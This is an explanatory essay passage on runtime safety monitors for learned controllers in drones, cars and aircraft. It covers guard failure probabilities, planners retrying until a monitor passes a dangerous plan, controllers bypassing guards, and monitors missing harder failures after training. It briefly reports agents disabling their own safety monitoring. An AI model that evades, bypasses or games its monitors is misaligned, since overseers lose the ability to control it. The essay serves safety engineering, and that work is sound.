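Littlewood and Rushby multiply the probability that the complex system fails on a demand by the probability that the guard is imperfect. This avoids the mistake of assuming independent failures, which Knight and Leveson's experiment exposed. A perfect guard never fails, so the whole system can fail only if the guard is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make the most pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect guard fails every time the complex system does. Even under that assumption, the two probabilities can be multiplied, because a fault in the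 guard is a permanent fact about its design and has no bearing on whether the complex system will fail on the next demand.

The figure of one in ten million is an average over two possibilities. The guard has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being perfect, in which case it never fails. If it is imperfect, every drone in the fleet carries the same fault, and on the pessimistic assumption the fleet fails once in 10,000 demands.

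Both inputs also need evidence. By the rule of three, showing that the complex system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free demands that are representative of real use. For the guard, Littlewood and Rushby consider chances of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but they admit that nobody has experience in estimating them. Even one in 1,000 is a demanding claim, given that NASA's geofencing algorithms had machine-checked proofs and the first hand translation into ordinary code still contained four bugs.

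Engineers cannot plausibly claim that a guard is perfect if it relies on a neural network for perception. The calculation then no longer applies, and they must again estimate how often two imperfect systems fail together.

### How a shared sensor swamps the calculation

The multiplication covers only faults that belong to one system or the other. If both rely on the same sensor and it fails, neither may act. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for such common-cause failures:

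chance of system failure ≤ C + (chance that the complex system fails × chance that the guard is imperfect)

The table applies this to several designs.

| Complex system fails | Guard is imperfect | Shared sensor fails | Upper limit on system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Never | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | No chance | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
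| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

If a sensor fails once in 100,000 demands, the whole system is about 100 times more likely to fail than the product of the guard's and the complex system's failure probabilities suggests. Making the guard perfect would then barely reduce the risk. Making the complex system 100 times less reliable would only double the limit on the failure probability, so engineers should focus on the sensor.

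C also includes failures caused by mistakes in requirements that both teams used. Such mistakes are hard to rule out, and British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no better than one in 100,000 for common-cause failures. Littlewood and Rushby use that figure in an example where the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and the guard has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect. The limit is then about one in 50,000.

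The assessor's opinions of the complex system and the guard can also be linked. If the complex system fails in testing, an assessor might suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so lose confidence in the guard too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) treat this as a separate problem that the multiplication does not solve. Littlewood and Rushby describe one remedy, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure of one claim and 90% sure of the other has doubts of 5% and 10%, and so can be at least 85% sure of the product of the claims, whether or not the doubts are linked.

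### How much the primary controller must still contribute

A flight controller works continuously, so engineers measure its failures per hour instead of per demand. Littlewood and Rushby's formula takes the same form for hourly rates. If a learned controller would cause an accident once in 100 hours without its guard, and the guard has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the upper limit on the accident rate is one in 100,000 hours, plus any common-cause failures.

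The guard's factor of 1,000 is far from enough to meet an airliner's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The primary controller on its own must still fail no more than once in a million hours. Demonstrating this by testing takes about three million failure-free hours, or about four months for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Without credit for the guard, the same fleet would need 342 years.

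Architecture can therefore reduce an impossible testing programme to one that is large but feasible. This is a strong argument for guards, but developers still need a good deal of evidence that the learned component is safe. Similarly, the excellent record of Auto GCAS depends partly on pilots seldom needing rescue. A small drone over farmland has a much easier safety target, so its safety case might rest almost entirely on the guard.

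### Keeping the guarantee when the controller changes

A company that updates its planner every month would like to assure the guard only once. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible. The result covers any primary controller, including one that knows the true state of the world and looks for the guard's mistakes.

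They begin with a common design that fails. A monitor tests each proposed action separately, and its false-admission rate, the chance that it passes a dangerous action, is 5%. Many planners respond to a rejection by proposing something else. Suppose the vehicle is in a situation where every proposal is dangerous. If the tests are independent, the chance that the monitor passes at least one of k proposals is

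1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The planner does not have to be malicious, because trying again is enough.

The tests may not be independent. If the same sensor error affects every test equally, the monitor passes either all the proposals or none, and retrying makes no difference. In the worst case, each proposal exposes a different error, and the chances of those errors add up.

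| Proposals tried | Errors fully shared | Errors independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

Language-model planners make this a practical concern because they can easily reword a rejected plan. A plan checker's error rate, measured on single plans, may not hold for a planner with unlimited attempts.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the monitor determine the permitted actions before it checks any proposal. The monitor estimates the range of states the vehicle could be in and permits only actions that would be safe in all of them. The controller can then propose any action, but the system carries it out only if it is permitted and otherwise hands control to the recovery function.

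Suppose a car's sensors estimate that a wall is 45 to 55 metres ahead, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor must assume the wall is 45 metres away, which allows a speed of up to 21.2 metres per second, ignoring delays. If the planner requests 25 metres per second, the monitor rejects the request, no matter how many times the planner repeats it.

Wan and colleagues proved that this approach is exactly what the guarantee requires. For the worst possible controller, the chance of carrying out a dangerous proposal equals the chance that the permitted set contains any dangerous action. Over a whole journey, the chance of breaking a safety limit is at most

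Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's estimated range. Σε is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the monitor calculates the permitted set wrongly. η is the remaining risk in the design, including the recovery function. If the calculation follows fixed rules that engineers have verified, ε is zero. If Γ and η are then each one in 1,000, the limit is one in 500 for any planner, before or after an update.

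A poor planner can still make the vehicle useless by constantly triggering the recovery function, but it cannot raise this limit. This is compatible with the earlier conclusion that a controller which needs rescuing more often is more dangerous, because η must already cover every rescue that even the worst controller could demand. If each rescue has a small chance of failing, a journey with thousands of rescues could make η too large to be useful. Engineers would then need to know how often the real controller needs rescuing, and the guarantee would depend on that controller.

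Γ is easy to underestimate as well. A monitor might track 13 quantities, such as position, speed and heading, with a 95% confidence range for each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 ranges are right is 0.95¹³, or 51%.

### Closing every route around the guard

The theorem also assumes that the controller cannot bypass the guard. Every command to the motors or brakes must pass through the guard, and nothing the controller reports may loosen the check. A rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence would break this assumption, because a faulty controller might always report high confidence.

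Even a rare bypass limits how much risk the guard can remove. If a planner can reach the motors directly 1% of the time, and 10% of its commands at those times are dangerous, then one command in 1,000 is dangerous and unchecked, however good the guard is.

Separate hardware, as in NASA's Safeguard unit and the F-15's floating limiter, is the most convincing way to prevent a system from bypassing its monitor. Software agents often have access to the computers that their monitors run on, so the assumption that they cannot bypass those monitors is harder to defend. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

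Wan and colleagues' proof covers a single guard. A delivery drone might have one guard for its flight commands and another for releasing the parcel, and whether a release is safe depends on where the drone is about to fly. Engineers would need a new analysis for such a design.

### When the monitor cannot tell two states apart

Permitting only actions that are safe in every possible state can leave very little to permit. Suppose a car approaches an object that could be an empty cardboard box or a concrete block. Driving on is safe in one case and dangerous in the other. Wan and colleagues proved that any monitor, however clever, must satisfy

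ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the maximum acceptable chance, set by the designer, that the monitor permits a dangerous action, such as driving into a block. β is the chance that it forbids driving on when the object is only a box. δ measures how much the monitor's observations differ between the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap.

If the box and the block look identical to the sensors, δ is 0. A monitor that permits driving into a block at most 1% of the time must stop the car for at least 99% of boxes. If better sensors raise δ to 0.9, it could stop for as few as 9% of boxes. Looking for longer helps only if the extra observations differ between the two cases.

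Engineers can deal with this limit on monitoring in three ways. They can make the dangerous case impossible, for instance by fencing the road so that nobody can leave a block there. They can have the car take an action that is safe in both cases, such as steering around the object. Or they can hand control to the recovery function whenever the monitor's result is uncertain, which is safe but may be too disruptive for everyday driving.

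### A better controller can be harder to monitor

Wan and colleagues' guarantee depends on a monitor that is reliable in every state the vehicle could reach. Developers of learned monitors usually measure how many of one controller's failures the monitor catches in tests, which is weaker evidence. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such evidence can go out of date.

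In their experiment, a simulated robot arm had to place a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model served as the monitor, judging from a picture whether the arm had succeeded. In one common failure, called a "hover", the gripper was still holding the cube in the air. The researchers trained the robot on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. They did not use the monitor's verdicts in training, so the robot was not rewarded for deceiving the monitor.

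| | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the monitor accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that ended in an undetected hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The monitor had not changed. Training had removed most of the obvious hovers, and a larger share of the rest were below the tray's rim, which could hide the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the monitor accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

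This result supports both views. Improving the robot cut undetected hovers by more than 80% with no change to the monitor, which favors working on the learned component. But a developer who assumed the monitor would still miss 31% of hovers would have predicted undetected hovers in 0.54% of attempts, and the actual rate was about 60% higher.

The size of the shift may be specific to this set-up. Only 175 hovers remained after training, and Guan and colleagues found that about half of the increase in the monitor's miss rate also appeared when they refitted the robot's settings to all its attempts, good and bad. Even so, after an update, developers should test the monitor on the new controller's failures and keep a set of deliberately difficult cases that fall close to the line between success and failure.

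### Harms that nobody specified

A guard can enforce every limit on its designers' list and still allow harm, because the list is wrong or incomplete.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident on American Airlines Flight 903 on 12 May 1997. The pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had correctly detected the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates impossible, so the monitor, as specified, treated the readings as a sign of faulty electronics and triggered a reset.

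On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier.

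In both cases, engineers had identified the general danger but chosen the wrong thing to measure. Other harms are missing from the list. The published robotaxi data cover crashes and injuries, and Waymo does well on both. But Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. A car can block a fire engine without hitting anything, speeding or leaving its service area.

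Hazards missing from the list limit what a guard can achieve, as a shared sensor does. Suppose the listed hazards account for 90% of the harm an unguarded system would do, and the guard prevents 99.9% of the harm from those hazards. About 10% of the original harm remains, nearly all from unlisted hazards. Making the guard ten times better would change almost nothing, while finding and guarding against half of the missing hazards would cut the remaining harm nearly in half.

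A learned controller might avoid some of these harms even though nobody wrote rules against them. For example, one that has learned from human drivers may pull over for a siren. This is an advantage over a guard that enforces only written limits, but developers can rely on it only as far as they have tested it, and they cannot write tests for harms they have not thought of.

Careful analysis can identify more hazards before a system enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend methods that examine the people and organisations around a system as well as its parts. They cite a study that applied one such method to prescription-drug monitoring and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for safety cases in which engineers record "defeaters", or specific reasons to doubt a claim,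 which reviewers can then investigate. One example is the possibility that the analysis has missed certain hazards.

Other hazards will appear only in use. Developers can look for them by tracking warning signs short of an accident. If a car should keep a metre away from pedestrians, the company can count how often it comes closer. One car with many violations may have a dirty sensor, and a high rate across the fleet suggests a flaw in the design or the safety case. But somebody has to choose these indicators too, and a count of close passes would not have shown that parked robotaxis were delaying fire engines. That information came from the city, so companies also need a way for outsiders to report harm, and the authority to halt or restrict the service while they investigate.
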